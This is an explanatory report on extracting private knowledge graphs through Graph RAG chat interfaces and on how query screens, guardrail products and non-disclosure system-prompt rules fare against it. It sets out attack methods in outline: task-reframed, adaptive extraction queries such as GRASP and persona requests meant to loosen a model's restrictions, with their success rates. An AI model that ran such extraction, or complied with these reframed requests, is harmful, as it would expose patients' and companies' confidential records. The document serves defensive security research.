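# Screening queries for knowledge-graph extraction in Graph RAG systems

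## Graph RAG, knowledge-graph extraction and query screening

In graph retrieval-augmented generation (Graph RAG), a language model answers questions using entities and relations retrieved from a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph stores facts as entities (people, firms, diseases) joined by typed relations such as "approves" or "treats". Organisations use Graph RAG to put a chat interface on records they keep private, such as internal documents or patient files. Since the answers come from those records, a user can rebuild part of the graph from the replies. This is called knowledge-graph extraction. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Graphs Don't Stay Secret*, and Liu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, have measured it on systems they set up themselves.

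One defence is query screening, which checks the user's query before retrieval and either allows or blocks it. The screen may be a small trained classifier, a language model instructed to label the query's intent (an LLM judge), a general moderation service or a commercial guardrail product. How much extraction it can stop depends on how clearly the query alone shows its purpose.

### From passages to graphs

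A language model stores what it learned in training in its parameters, which makes that knowledge hard to inspect, correct or extend. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) paired a model with an external store of text that it could draw on when answering a question. Their system had a retriever, which turned the question into a vector of numbers and found the passages whose vectors matched it best, and a generator, which wrote an answer from the question and those passages. The store was Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of up to 100 words. Replacing the store changes the answers without any retraining. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) also spares a company from training a model on sensitive data, which Song and colleagues count among its advantages, although the model still receives that data when someone asks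 a question.

Retrieving passages works well for questions whose answer is in one place. It works badly when the answer depends on links scattered across many documents or on the whole collection. The second weakness led Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*, to build Microsoft's GraphRAG, a specific piece of software whose name is written as one word. It places a knowledge graph between the documents and the model. The term "knowledge graph" has no settled definition. Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs*, define it inclusively as a graph of data meant to gather and convey knowledge of the real world, with entities as nodes and relations as edges. They distinguish open graphs such as Wikidata, which anyone can download, from enterprise graphs. Extraction is a concern for enterprise graphs because companies usually keep them private.

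Peng et al. (2024), in *Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, divide a Graph RAG system's work into indexing, retrieval and generation. Indexing happens once, before users submit queries. In Edge and colleagues' procedure, the software splits the documents into chunks and prompts a language model to extract the entities in each chunk, the relationships between them, and a short description of each. Their example is an invented news item about NeoChip, a chipmaker that Quantum Systems bought in 2016. The model produces one entity for each firm and one relationship, whose description records that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip from 2016 until NeoChip went public. The software then merges duplicates, so a fact scattered across a dozen emails can end up in one record. Mentions under the same name become a single node, and repeated relationships become a single edge weighted by the number of repeats.

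The system converts the user's question into an embedding, a vector that lies close to those of texts with similar meaning. It compares this with the embedding of every entity's description and keeps the closest few as seed entities. Microsoft's *Local Search* documentation describes these as access points into the graph, from which the software collects connected entities, relationships and the associated chunks of source text. The software then ranks and trims these candidates to fit a fixed-size context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. *Local graph search*, from the documentation of the graph-database company Memgraph, gives a medical-records example in which the search finds the patient named in the question, then adds the symptoms, treatments and similar patients connected to that node.

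What reaches the model in the last stage is a context that Song and colleagues write as

C(q) = V(q) ⊕ R(q) ⊕ T(q),

where q is the query, V, R and T are the entities, relations and texts retrieved for it, and ⊕ means joining them end to end. The records usually arrive as tables or lists. The model writes its reply from this context and the question. A question about one symptom can therefore put a patient's treatments, and some details of other patients, in front of the model as well, and at this point only the model's reading of the question keeps the surplus out of the answer.

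### Triples, neighbourhoods and what a leak exposes

A knowledge graph is made up of triples (u, r, v), where u is the source entity, r is the relation type and v is the destination entity. Fu, Ning and colleagues (2026) give the example (Alice, works for, Company B) in *Differentially Private GraphRAG*. "Alice works at Company B" and "Alice is employed by Company B" both reduce to that triple. The order of the entities matters in a directed graph, because "works for" points from Alice to Company B and "employs" points from Company B to Alice. Some Graph RAG software stores undirected edges and loses this distinction.

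For a target entity t in a graph with relation set E, the one-hop relation set is every triple that has t at either end:

E(t) = {(u, r, v) in E : u = t or v = t}.

The one-hop subgraph is that set together with the entities in it. For an employee, it might include the person's manager, the services the person owns and the payments the person approves. Song and colleagues take this subgraph as the attacker's goal. They argue that disconnected edges from all over a graph are hard to assemble into anything useful, while a complete neighbourhood gives the attacker a profile of one person or firm and the names of the next targets. The retriever is also built to fetch something close to this subgraph, so a query that names the target normally retrieves much of its neighbourhood. However, relations that the ranking removes never reach the model and cannot leak through its answer to that query.

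A leaked edge reveals two separable facts, such as that Alice has some link to Company B and that the link is employment. Fu and colleagues call these connectivity and relation semantics. Exposing either can do harm. In a hospital's graph, a bare link between a named patient and a cancer drug is already a strong hint about the patient's health, and the relation type shows whether the patient takes the drug, is allergic to it or took part in a trial of it. A patient's one-hop subgraph may list every diagnosis and medication on file. Liu and colleagues note that disclosing such records without authorisation could breach data-protection law, including the European Union's GDPR.

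The other kind of loss is commercial. In *Making Theft Useless*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) describe a drug company that uses its graph of compounds, genes and diseases to run a paid research service. A rival with a copy could offer or use the same service without paying to build the graph. As an example of that cost, they cite Cyc, a knowledge base that experts built by hand for an estimated $120 million, or about $5.71 per statement. A graph that a language model extracts from existing documents should cost far less per fact. Wang and colleagues also assume that the thief takes the whole file, by breaking in or through an insider, whereas someone using the chat interface collects fragments. Those fragments are still valuable because, as Song and colleagues note, graph records are already normalised and machine-readable, so they can go straight into another database, along with the owner's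 choices about which relation types to track.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines protected knowledge as content that may support an answer but that the system must not reveal beyond what a disclosure policy permits. It defines disclosure as the release or reconstruction of that content past the policy's limit. A doctor may properly ask which drugs one patient takes, but the same triple can help another user who has been querying patients across the ward to reconstruct their records. A defender therefore has to write the policy before trying to block disclosure, and the limit will often depend on quantity and purpose, which are harder to specify than a list of forbidden fields.

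### The attacker as an ordinary user

Song and colleagues consider three kinds of attacker: a malicious insider, an outsider with stolen insider credentials, and an external customer with authorised access. The attacker uses the normal chat window or programming interface and sees only the answers, not the graph, its schema, the retrieved records or the model's parameters. The attacker knows the general field and the name of the target entity but none of its relations, and can send at most a few dozen queries per target, because large-scale probing would set off anomaly detection. Since the limit applies to each target separately, an attacker interested in fifty employees can send fifty times as many queries in total.

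Other studies assume slightly different attackers. Fu and colleagues assume one who already knows the names of all the entities a relation could point to and lacks only the relations. They deliberately chose this pessimistic assumption so that a defence gets no credit for hiding names that are already public. Liu and colleagues also consider an untargeted attacker, who accepts any part of the graph. In all three papers the attacker can adapt later queries to earlier answers. Planting false documents and compromising the servers are separate problems, which Fu and colleagues explicitly exclude.

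An overt extraction request asks the system to repeat or list what it retrieved. A task-reframed query seeks the same records but presents the request as legitimate work on them.

### Where a provider can intervene

Controls can be applied at five points in the pipeline while the system is running. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a survey by Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026), arranges defences in much the same order, from query filtering to system-level monitoring.

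| Control point | What the control works from | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before retrieval | The user's identity and the text of the query | Login and role checks, query screening |
| On the retrieved records | The records selected for this query, the user's permissions | Removing records the user may not read, masking personal data |
| In the model's instructions | The model's tendency to follow them | A rule against disclosing retrieved content |
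| On the answer | The finished text, and the records behind it | Withholding an answer that copies out too many records |
| Across a user's history | The run of queries and answers over time | Rate limits, tracking how much of a neighbourhood one account has received |

Role checks are the oldest of these, and an attacker with a valid login passes them. The review *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that a permission check before retrieval does little to control what the model writes once it has the context, so newer designs filter individual entities and check permissions again before the records enter the context. This limits what an attacker can reach with a stolen account, but it doesn't stop misuse by an insider whose job requires access to the records.

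Query screening has an advantage over every later control because a blocked query never brings private records into the context. But the screen must judge each query without seeing those records, so it cannot tell whether a request would return two relations or forty. It also usually considers each query alone. Xu and colleagues distinguish attacks on a target fixed in advance from attacks that seek an aggregate result, such as recovering as much unknown content as possible through repeated or adaptive queries. They argue that defending against aggregate attacks calls for examining queries together instead of one at a time. Researchers have mostly not built such defences. In Xu and colleagues' collection of papers on RAG security, 31 of the 64 that mainly present attacks address aggregate targets, compared with 2 of the 56 that mainly present defences. These counts include document poisoning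 as well as extraction, so they describe RAG security as a whole.

An owner can also alter the source documents before the graph is built, or alter the stored graph itself. Fu and colleagues do the first. Their method randomly replaces or deletes each relation, favoring replacements close in meaning, under a form of differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about the protected input). For example, "Alice works at Company B" may become "Alice founded Company B". In their tests this hid relation types much better than it hid connections, and it usually reduced accuracy on ordinary questions, as expected when the graph contains false statements. Wang and colleagues instead add plausible false facts to the stored graph and give the legitimate service a secret key for filtering them out. Anyone who steals the file gets a corrupted graph, but the method does not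 protect against extraction through the service, the threat described here, because the filter removes the false facts before the records reach the model.

### Scoring an attack and a screen

Researchers evaluate a query screen by its block rate, the share of attack queries it stops, and its false-positive rate, the share of legitimate queries or sessions it flags. Neither rate measures how much of the graph leaked, so researchers also compare the relations the attacker reports with those in the graph.

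Suppose a supplier in a company's graph has five relations. The attacker reports four, and three of them are right. Precision is the share of reported relations that are right, 3/4 or 75%. Recall is the share of the true relations that the attacker found, 3/5 or 60%. Reconstruction F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, on a scale from 0 to 100:

F1 = 2 × 75 × 60 / (75 + 60) = 66.7.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays near the lower of the two. An attacker who reported a single relation and got it right would have 100% precision and 20% recall, which gives an F1 of 33.3%, compared with an ordinary average of 60%. Guessing wildly also gives a low F1, because it raises recall but greatly reduces precision. The block rate and F1 need not change together, because a single query that gets through may return a dozen relations, and a blocked query may have targeted relations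 the attacker already had.

The score depends on how a correct relation is defined. Under pair matching, a reported relation is correct if it joins the right two entities. Type matching is stricter because it also requires the right relation type. Suppose the attacker's fourth report named a real customer of the supplier but gave the relation as "owns" where the graph has "sells to". Type matching counts this as an error, so F1 is 66.7 as before. Pair matching counts it as correct, which raises precision to 100%, recall to 80% and F1 to 88.9. Type matching is closer to measuring what a thief would want, because a list of linked entities without relation types is of limited use for rebuilding a working graph, though exposing the pairs alone may be bad enough for privacy.

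Papers apply the stricter test in different ways. Song and colleagues require the reported type to match the type in the graph exactly, and the direction too where the graph has one. A reply that paraphrases "approves" as "signs off on" can therefore count as a miss even though its meaning is clear, so their typed scores are a somewhat conservative measure of what leaked. Fu and colleagues have a language model judge whether the reported type means the same as the true one. For their main results, Liu and colleagues instead measure the percentage of the records retrieved for a query that appear in the answer. This percentage excludes relations that the retriever never fetched, so a leakage of 70% there measures something different from an F1 of 70 in the other two papers.

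## What moderation and guardrail services are documented to detect

A provider that wants to screen queries can use an existing product instead of building one. OpenAI offers a free Moderation API. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a set of filters called Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, and Microsoft includes a filter called Prompt Shields in its Azure cloud services. Meta publishes Llama Guard 4, a classifier that deployers can run on their own hardware. The vendors' documentation describes what each product is designed to detect but gives little information about how often it succeeds.

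A user of a company's Graph RAG assistant might ask, "Who does Dana Reyes report to, and which payments can she approve?" The user could be a new colleague who needs an invoice signed, or someone who plans to impersonate Reyes's manager or is collecting the company's approval structure one employee at a time. Song and colleagues count the authority to approve sensitive actions among the relationships that organisations typically treat as confidential.

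### Inputs, outputs and settings

The products differ in what text they check, what they return and how much of the policy the deployer can write.

| Filter | Reads | Returns | Fixed categories | What the deployer can set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Moderation API | Query, answer or both | An overall flag, and a yes/no label and 0–1 score per category | Thirteen kinds of harmful content | Its own thresholds on the scores |
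| Bedrock content filters | Query and answer | A block or a detection notice | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct | Strictness for each category |
| Bedrock prompt-attack filter | Query | A block or a detection notice | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, prompt leakage | Strictness |
| Bedrock denied topics | Query and answer | A block or a detection notice | None | Up to 30 topics |
| Bedrock sensitive-information filters | Query and answer | A block, a masked text or a detection notice | 31 types of personal data and credentials | Extra text patterns |
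| Llama Guard 4 | Query, or answer with the query as context | "Safe" or "unsafe", with codes for the hazards | Fourteen hazards | New or rewritten hazard descriptions |
| Azure Prompt Shields | Query and third-party documents | True or false for "detected" and "filtered" | Four classes of user attack, ten of document attack | Where it runs, and whether it blocks or only annotates |

Each of these services can screen queries only if the deployer calls it before retrieval. OpenAI's moderation endpoint accepts text by itself, so an application can send it the user's question and wait for the result before retrieving any records. OpenAI also offers moderation within a generation request, which returns scores for the model's input and output together. The model still writes its answer in that mode, so the application can withhold the answer but cannot keep the retrieved records out of the model's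 context.

Amazon Bedrock also lets deployers choose what text a guardrail checks. AWS explains in *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* that an application can attach a guardrail to a model call or send text to the guardrail without calling a model. It adds that a RAG application may need to check only the user's input, not the search results. This should avoid false alarms from words in the records, but it leaves the filter with only the question as evidence.

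A flag from one of these services also does not necessarily block a request. OpenAI advises developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policies rather than automatic decisions to block, and suggests using them for logging, routing and human review. It plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so developers who set their own thresholds may have to recalibrate them.

### Harmful content

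OpenAI's thirteen categories are variations on harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The question about Reyes contains no insult, threat, sexual content or violence, which leaves the "illicit" category. OpenAI defines this as advice or instruction on committing illicit acts, and gives "how to shoplift" as an example. The fuller definition in its API reference, *Moderations*, includes advice that helps with "the planning or execution of wrongdoing". A fraudster could use the answer about Reyes in planning, as they could a staff directory, but neither the question nor the answer gives instructions for wrongdoing. None of the thirteen definitions mentions privacy, intellectual property or the bulk disclosure of a deployer's data.

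Bedrock's content filters work in much the same way. For each category, the service rates a message's likelihood of being harmful as none, low, medium or high, according to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. The deployer can set different levels of strictness for queries and answers. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* defines misconduct, the broadest of the five harms, as text that "seeks or provides information about engaging in criminal activity", or about harming, defrauding or taking advantage of a person, group or institution. Someone who announced a plan to cheat the company out of its customer list might trigger this filter. The Reyes question contains no such plan, and a stricter setting would only make the filter act more readily on the same five harms.

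These categories miss the question because they describe harm in the text itself. A death threat is a threat whichever company's chatbot receives it, so a vendor can train one classifier and sell it to every customer. But answering the same question about Reyes's approvals may or may not breach confidentiality, depending on the company and who asks. A public agency may publish the names of everyone who can sign for a payment. A bank may restrict that information to its finance team, in which case Reyes's manager could be given the answer but a contractor could not.

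A call to the Moderation API contains the text or image to classify, but no information about who owns the records behind the chatbot or which of them the user may read. If the vendor added a fixed category broad enough to flag the Reyes question, the filter would also flag it when her manager asked, along with a large share of the questions people ask a company assistant.

### Privacy and intellectual property in Llama Guard

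Llama Guard 4, Meta's 12-billion-parameter classifier, has fixed categories for privacy and intellectual property. Its model card, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, lists fourteen hazard categories. Thirteen come from a taxonomy by MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, and Meta added one for abuse of code interpreters. The privacy category covers responses containing "sensitive, nonpublic personal information that could undermine someone's physical, digital, or financial security". The intellectual-property category covers responses that "may violate the intellectual property rights of any third party".

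Meta words both definitions as rules about answers, but deployers can also apply the classifier to queries. In Meta's sample code, the classifier labels a question about making a bomb "unsafe" and returns the code for weapons, so it in effect classifies a query by what the user is asking for.

The privacy hazard comes closest to covering the Reyes question. Knowing which payments she approves could help someone send a fraudulent invoice, which arguably bears on financial security. But the same is true of many facts about who does what in a company, and the classifier cannot determine whether this company keeps them private. A question about a patient's diagnosis would fit the definition better because the subject is plainly sensitive. The filter might then correctly flag the record as sensitive and still make the wrong decision, because the patient's doctor also has to ask about the diagnosis.

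A deployer can move this boundary by changing the category descriptions in the classifier's instructions. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* supplies longer descriptions that can be used there. In these, privacy covers "sensitive, personal information about private individuals", with no requirement that the information be nonpublic or endanger anyone's security. This could bring more questions about employees into the category, including more of the legitimate ones.

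The intellectual-property hazard is a worse fit for knowledge-graph extraction. A company's knowledge graph belongs to the deployer, which is not obviously a "third party" to a conversation with its own chatbot. Even if the deployer did count as a third party, the classifier would need information about who compiled the relations and what the user had permission to do with them. Meta lists intellectual property among the hazards that may require factual, up-to-date knowledge to judge fully, and it recommends more complex systems for uses that are highly sensitive to these hazards.

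Llama Guard has more information when it checks an answer, because it also receives the query as context. When it checks a query, the deployer must leave the answer out. An answer that listed a patient's medications would show what kind of information was about to leave the system, but not whether the user had a right to it. Meta points out that checking answers also gives the main model a chance to respond safely to a bad request. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking queries reduced violations more than checking answers did, but also caused more refusals overall.

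The classifier makes a fair number of mistakes even within its own categories. In Meta's English test, it caught 69% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones, averaged over thirteen hazards. Meta does not give a separate figure for privacy.

### Attempts to override the model's instructions

Prompt-attack filters are more relevant to extraction, because some attackers try to get private data by first bypassing the model's rules. *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* divides these attacks into three types. Jailbreaks are prompts meant to defeat the model's built-in safety training. Prompt injection is an attempt to replace the developer's instructions with the user's. Prompt leakage is an attempt to reveal the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or "other confidential configuration details".

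Prompt leakage is about confidentiality, but AWS defines it in terms of how the developer set up the assistant and does not mention retrieved records. One of AWS's examples is a request to repeat the text before the user's message, which in a RAG system may include records. The filter could stop some overt extraction requests, even though AWS did not describe it as a defence against them. There is no evident reason it would stop the Reyes question, which does not ask about the assistant's instructions and requests something the company built the assistant to provide.

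Deployers can also lose this protection through their settings. Bedrock offers its filters in two tiers, Standard and Classic, and AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* lists prompt-leakage detection only for Standard. With two of Bedrock's methods for calling a model, the application must tag the user's text so that the filter can distinguish it from the developer's instructions, which often look similar. Without the tags, the filter does not check for prompt attacks.

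Prompt Shields follows the same approach. Microsoft lists four classes of user attack: attempts to change the system's rules, fake conversation inserted into a query, role-play that gives the model a new persona, and encoded text. It contrasts these with ordinary requests, which match the system's intended use and don't try to get around its rules, and gives the example of a question about the top conclusions from yesterday's meeting. The Reyes question is also an ordinary request in this sense.

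Prompt Shields has a category for documents called "Information Gathering", which Microsoft defines as commands related to accessing, changing, deleting or stealing data. The filter checks emails, web pages and other third-party content for such commands, which an outsider may have hidden there to hijack the model. But someone extracting a knowledge graph through the chat window can simply type a question, without planting a document.

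Microsoft's product page goes somewhat further than its technical documentation, presenting Prompt Shields as a guard against exploits that can include "exfiltrating sensitive data". The surrounding text is about prompt injection, so the claim is reasonable for data theft that depends on manipulating the model. It doesn't extend to an authorised user who asks for the data in the normal way, although a buyer could take it to mean that the product protects private records in general.

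Meta handles prompt attacks with a separate classifier, Llama Prompt Guard 2, which labels a text "benign" or "malicious". Meta trained it on a large collection of injections and jailbreaks, and recommends that developers train it further on data from their own application. A developer could include examples of extraction in that data, but would have to collect and label them first.

### Personal identifiers

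Bedrock's sensitive-information filters address privacy more directly. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* lists 31 built-in types of personal data and credentials, from names and addresses to passport numbers and access keys. (PII stands for personally identifiable information.) The filter can block a whole message or replace each item with a label such as "NAME". The deployer can also add regular expressions, which match text that follows a set pattern, such as booking numbers.

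"Dana Reyes" is a name, so this is the only built-in filter that could react to the question. If the deployer sets it to block names in queries, the filter blocks this question and every other question about a named person, no matter who asks. If the deployer chooses masking instead and the filter runs before retrieval, it removes the name the retriever needs to find Reyes in the graph. AWS suggests blocking for uses such as general questions about public documents, where users have little reason to enter personal data, but users of an assistant for staff records often need to enter it.

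The deployer could instead mask only the answers. Suppose the assistant replies that Reyes reports to Tom Hale and approves payments to a supplier, Northgate. The filter should hide both people's names, but the reply would still reveal that the person approves payments to Northgate, and the user already knows who that person is. AWS does not treat names within organisation names as personal names, and none of the built-in types covers a relationship, so a graph of companies and their contracts could pass through almost unchanged. Regular expressions help little because a model can express the relation "approves" in many ways, most of which also appear in harmless sentences.

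AWS says that the filter also does not check the results a tool returns to the model. If the model retrieves records by calling a tool, any personal data in them would reach it unmasked, although the filter would still check the final answer.

Bedrock also has a check designed with RAG in mind, called contextual grounding, which compares the answer with the retrieved source and the user's question. It can flag an answer that adds unsupported information or doesn't address the question. An answer that copied out all of Reyes's records when a user asked for them would do well on both counts, because the check is meant to catch errors and the copied records are accurate.

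### Denied topics and custom categories

The vendors did not sell harm filters as protection against data extraction. OpenAI introduced its current general moderation model in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, promising better detection of harmful text and images. AWS suggests using Bedrock Guardrails to filter toxic messages, block illegal investment advice at a bank and remove personal data from call-centre summaries. By these standards, the Moderation API is right to pass the Reyes question. Song and colleagues found that it blocked none of their task-reframed queries, as one would expect from its list of categories.

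AWS and Meta also let deployers cover needs that the fixed categories omit. In Bedrock, deployers do this by setting denied topics. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* gives the example of a bank that doesn't want its assistant to discuss investment advice. The deployer names and defines the topic and can add up to five sample phrases of at most 100 characters each. The definition can be up to 200 characters long in the Classic tier and 1,000 in Standard. Bedrock then compares queries and answers with each topic and can return a prepared message in place of anything that matches.

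A company could define a topic called "Employee responsibilities" as questions or information about an employee's reporting line, approvals or ownership of systems. The Reyes question would clearly match. This is an advantage over the fixed categories, because the company can state which subjects it considers sensitive. It would suit an assistant that has no reason to discuss staff, such as one that answers customers' questions about products.

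The denied topic would block one of the main functions of an assistant that staff use to find the right person to approve an invoice. The company would want to allow the question for some users, but AWS tells deployers not to write exceptions into a topic's definition, and denied topics have no setting for the user's role. AWS also advises against using topics to catch particular names, such as Reyes. Bedrock has a separate word filter for exact words and phrases, but it would block her name for everyone.

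The application can work around part of this problem because it specifies which guardrail to use each time it calls Bedrock. It could send contractors' questions through a guardrail with the denied topic and the finance team's questions through one without it. The login system would then determine who may see what, and the guardrail would only have to recognise the subject. This would keep contractors away from approval records but, like any role check, would not stop someone with a valid finance login from copying them.

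Another approach is to make extraction itself the denied topic. This is somewhat at odds with AWS's description of the feature as a filter for "a theme or a subject", since a routine question about Reyes's approvals and an attempt to reconstruct all her relationships have the same subject but differ in how much the user wants and why. Still, a request may contain wording that the filter can associate with extraction, especially if the deployer supplies samples. Song and colleagues combined such a topic with Bedrock's harm and prompt-attack filters, and together they blocked more than half of the attack queries.

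Llama Guard is more flexible because Meta lets developers replace the standard list of hazards with their own descriptions, with or without examples. The classifier reads these each time it judges a message. A company could describe the records it wants to protect and the kinds of request it considers excessive. Several benchmarks have tested how reliably guard models follow such custom policies.

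Meta's format can also include earlier turns of a conversation, although the classifier judges only the latest message. A custom category could therefore cover a user who keeps asking for more of the same person's relationships. If the user asked about Reyes's manager today and her approvals tomorrow in a new chat, the classifier could detect the connection only if the application had saved the first conversation and included it with the new message.

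## Experiments with non-disclosure rules given to the answering model

A company can also write its policy into the answering model's system prompt, usually as a rule against revealing retrieved records. This needs no extra software, but the model must judge the user's intent while it writes the reply, with the private records already in its context. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes such rules as a defence at the generation stage, separate from blocking a query before retrieval.

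### Overt requests and general warnings

Liu and colleagues measured what a user can get by openly asking for the records. They took 5,000 emails from a public dataset of the energy company Enron's internal mail and 5,000 conversations between doctors and patients on the website HealthCareMagic. They built a graph from each set with Microsoft's GraphRAG and another with LightRAG, a lighter open-source alternative. For comparison, they loaded the same documents into an ordinary RAG system that retrieves passages. They sent each system 250 overt extraction requests aimed at particular subjects and repeated the test with three answering models.

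On the emails, GraphRAG's answers contained 41% to 74% of the relations it had retrieved, depending on the model. LightRAG's contained 44% to 60%, and the passage-based system's contained 3% to 6%. The gap between the graph-based systems and the passage-based one was smaller on the medical conversations, where the figures were 34% to 72% for GraphRAG, 28% to 34% for LightRAG and 13% to 14% for passages. Part of the gap arises because a passage-based system stores no relations and so had little to copy.

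The software had written most of the leaked text itself when it built the graph. With the model Qwen-Turbo, GraphRAG repeated long stretches of stored material in 195 of its 250 answers about the emails, but the wording came from an original email in only two of them. The same run still exposed 727 phone numbers, email addresses and similar details, compared with 48 from the passage-based system. The medical data showed no such difference in targeted details.

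These rates are for a request that Liu and colleagues had tuned to Graph RAG. Two plainer overt requests obtained about 1% or less of the retrieved relations from the same system. Together, 250 targeted queries recovered more than 27% of all the entities in the medical graph.

Liu and colleagues then tried non-disclosure rules on Qwen-Turbo, choosing one of five at random for each query. Three only warned against sensitive content. Another asked the model not to expose raw data from the knowledge base, and the last told it to leave out any fact found only there. Leakage fell slightly, and the number of personal details extracted from the emails hardly changed. A warning about "sensitive" content leaves the model to decide whether a list of who works with whom is sensitive. The rule against using facts found only in the knowledge base is clearer, but obeying it would make the knowledge base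 pointless. Liu and colleagues pooled the results for all five rules, so a good one could have gone unnoticed.

Other experiments changed the retrieved records. A stricter relevance threshold reduced leakage but, at high settings, left the model with almost nothing to answer from. Summarising the records reduced leakage from untargeted requests but sometimes increased leakage about a chosen subject, probably because a good summary keeps the facts the attacker asked for.

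### A rule that names the graph

Song and colleagues wrote a more specific rule, adding two instructions to GraphRAG's standard system prompt. One limited the model to summarised or abstracted information and prohibited it from giving the exact contents of the retrieved tables. The other prohibited it from disclosing the underlying graph, including its entities, relations and connections.

The experiment tested the rule with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model and a graph built from 5,000 Enron emails. It included ten queries about each of 50 randomly chosen entities, using six overt requests from earlier studies in turn. Two of the six asked for retrieved text, two asked for entities and relations, and two gave the model a persona meant to loosen its restrictions.

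| Overt request | Refusals without the rule | Refusals with the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text, version A | 0.2% | 29.9% |
| Text, version B | 99.6% | 100% |
| Entities and relations, version A | 17.6% | 100% |
| Entities and relations, version B | 8.4% | 100% |
| Persona, version A | 67.7% | 99.7% |
| Persona, version B | 100% | 100% |

Version B of the request for entities and relations is the one Liu and colleagues had tuned. GPT-4o-mini refused this version about one time in twelve without the rule and every time with the rule. A short rule can therefore stop an attack that had extracted much of what the system retrieved.

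The refusal rate somewhat overstates how well the rule worked. Song and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a word such as "sorry" or "cannot", but such a reply can still disclose something. In their main test, with the same rule and model, the two requests for entities and relations still recovered 12% and 17% of the connected pairs around the target entities, although most of the pairs they produced were wrong.

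The rule also worked much less well on Qwen3 30B, an open model from Alibaba. The same two requests recovered just over half of the connected pairs, and 17% to 20% of the relations with the correct type. This may help explain why Liu and colleagues found little benefit, since they tested their rules on a model from the same family. The other likely reason is that their rules were worded more vaguely, but no experiment has tested the two explanations separately.

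### How paraphrase spoils a copied graph

When the model does answer, the rule makes it reword the records. The clearest evidence comes from version A of the request for text, which GPT-4o-mini mostly continued to answer. Song and colleagues measured the overlap in wording between replies, expressed here on a scale from 0 to 100. Replies given without the rule had an average overlap of 62 with one another, but only 42 with replies given under the rule.

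Rewording especially damages relation types. A model might shorten "International Business Machines" to "IBM", which an attacker can easily correct. But "A reports to B" can become "B oversees A", which fails type matching because it changes the label and reverses the edge's direction. On Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, version A of the request for text recovered 33% of the connected pairs but scored 0.0 for typed relations.

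This makes the rule a better defence against copying a database than against invading someone's privacy. A rival who wants to load the relations into its own software has to correct the labels first, but someone who reads that Tom Hale oversees Dana Reyes has learned who her manager is, whatever label the graph uses. Song and colleagues used another language model to extract relations from the free-text replies, which may also have lost some relation types.

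### Task-reframed queries under the same rule

Song and colleagues' own attack, GRASP, presents the request for a target's relations as routine data work and adapts later queries to earlier answers. They allowed it up to ten queries on each of 50 entities with at least five relations. GraphRAG retrieved ten entities and ten relations per query, and the same non-disclosure rule applied throughout. The table gives reconstruction F1.

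| Answering model | Emails, type matching | Emails, pair matching | Medical, type matching | Medical, pair matching | Larger email graph, type matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.6 | 68.5 | 51.4 | 58.0 | 52.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.2 | 72.4 | 63.1 | 66.9 | 65.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.9 | 83.5 | 82.4 | 83.5 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 73.3 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 76.3 | Not reported |

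The rule made almost no difference to these queries. It lowered the attack's score by 0.5 points from 66.1 on GPT-4o-mini and by 2.1 points from 75.4 on Qwen3. It also caused little paraphrasing. The type-matching scores are close to the pair-matching scores in most cases, which means that when the attacker found a connection, the reply usually gave its exact label too.

A likely explanation is that the models never applied the rule literally. Answering "Who does Dana Reyes report to?" discloses a relation between two entities, so a model that obeyed the ban on disclosing relations would have to refuse. To check whether the rule made ordinary answers worse, Song and colleagues compared the system's answers to 200 ordinary questions with reference answers. The overlap fell only from 28.7 to 27.5 on GPT-4o-mini and rose slightly on Qwen3. The models evidently still disclosed relations when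 a question called for them and withheld them when a request looked like an attempt to copy the database, and a task-reframed query does not look like such an attempt.

For one patient in the HealthCareMagic medical graph, the attack recovered every relation, including a diagnosis of multiple kidney stones, the doctor's identity, the prescribed drugs and the imaging tests.

On the larger graph, which held more than 50,000 emails, scores were 5 to 13 points lower but still exceeded 50 on all three models tested. Retrieval may explain the drop more than the rule does, because a query can retrieve only a few relations, regardless of how many the graph holds. Even on the 5,000-email graph, Song and colleagues' attacks on GPT-4o-mini together failed to extract about 30% of the relations around the targets. They attribute this mainly to the retriever, which rarely selected those relations.

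Switching from GraphRAG to lighter software did not help the defender. With GPT-5-mini, the attack's recall rose from 68% on GraphRAG to 88% on LightRAG and 89% on nano-GraphRAG. Both lightweight systems store undirected relations, so the attacker is no longer penalised for getting the direction wrong. Allowing three queries per entity instead of ten helped only a little, and the attack still scored 63.2 on GPT-4o-mini. A rule that stops most attempts can therefore still leave much of a neighbourhood exposed.

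### An explicit instruction to reject

Song and colleagues next added to the existing rule, telling the model to reply only with a fixed rejection message whenever it detected an attempt to extract the graph's structure. This makes the answering model work much like an LLM judge, except that it has to classify the request and answer it in the same step.

The most effective defence that relied only on instructions reduced the attacker's F1 to 60.1 on GPT-4o-mini and 70.9 on Qwen3, which was still more than nine-tenths of the score with no rule. Instructions to paraphrase the records, or to quote only the parts relevant to the question, left F1 between 63.8 and 66.1 on GPT-4o-mini and at about 71.5 on Qwen3.

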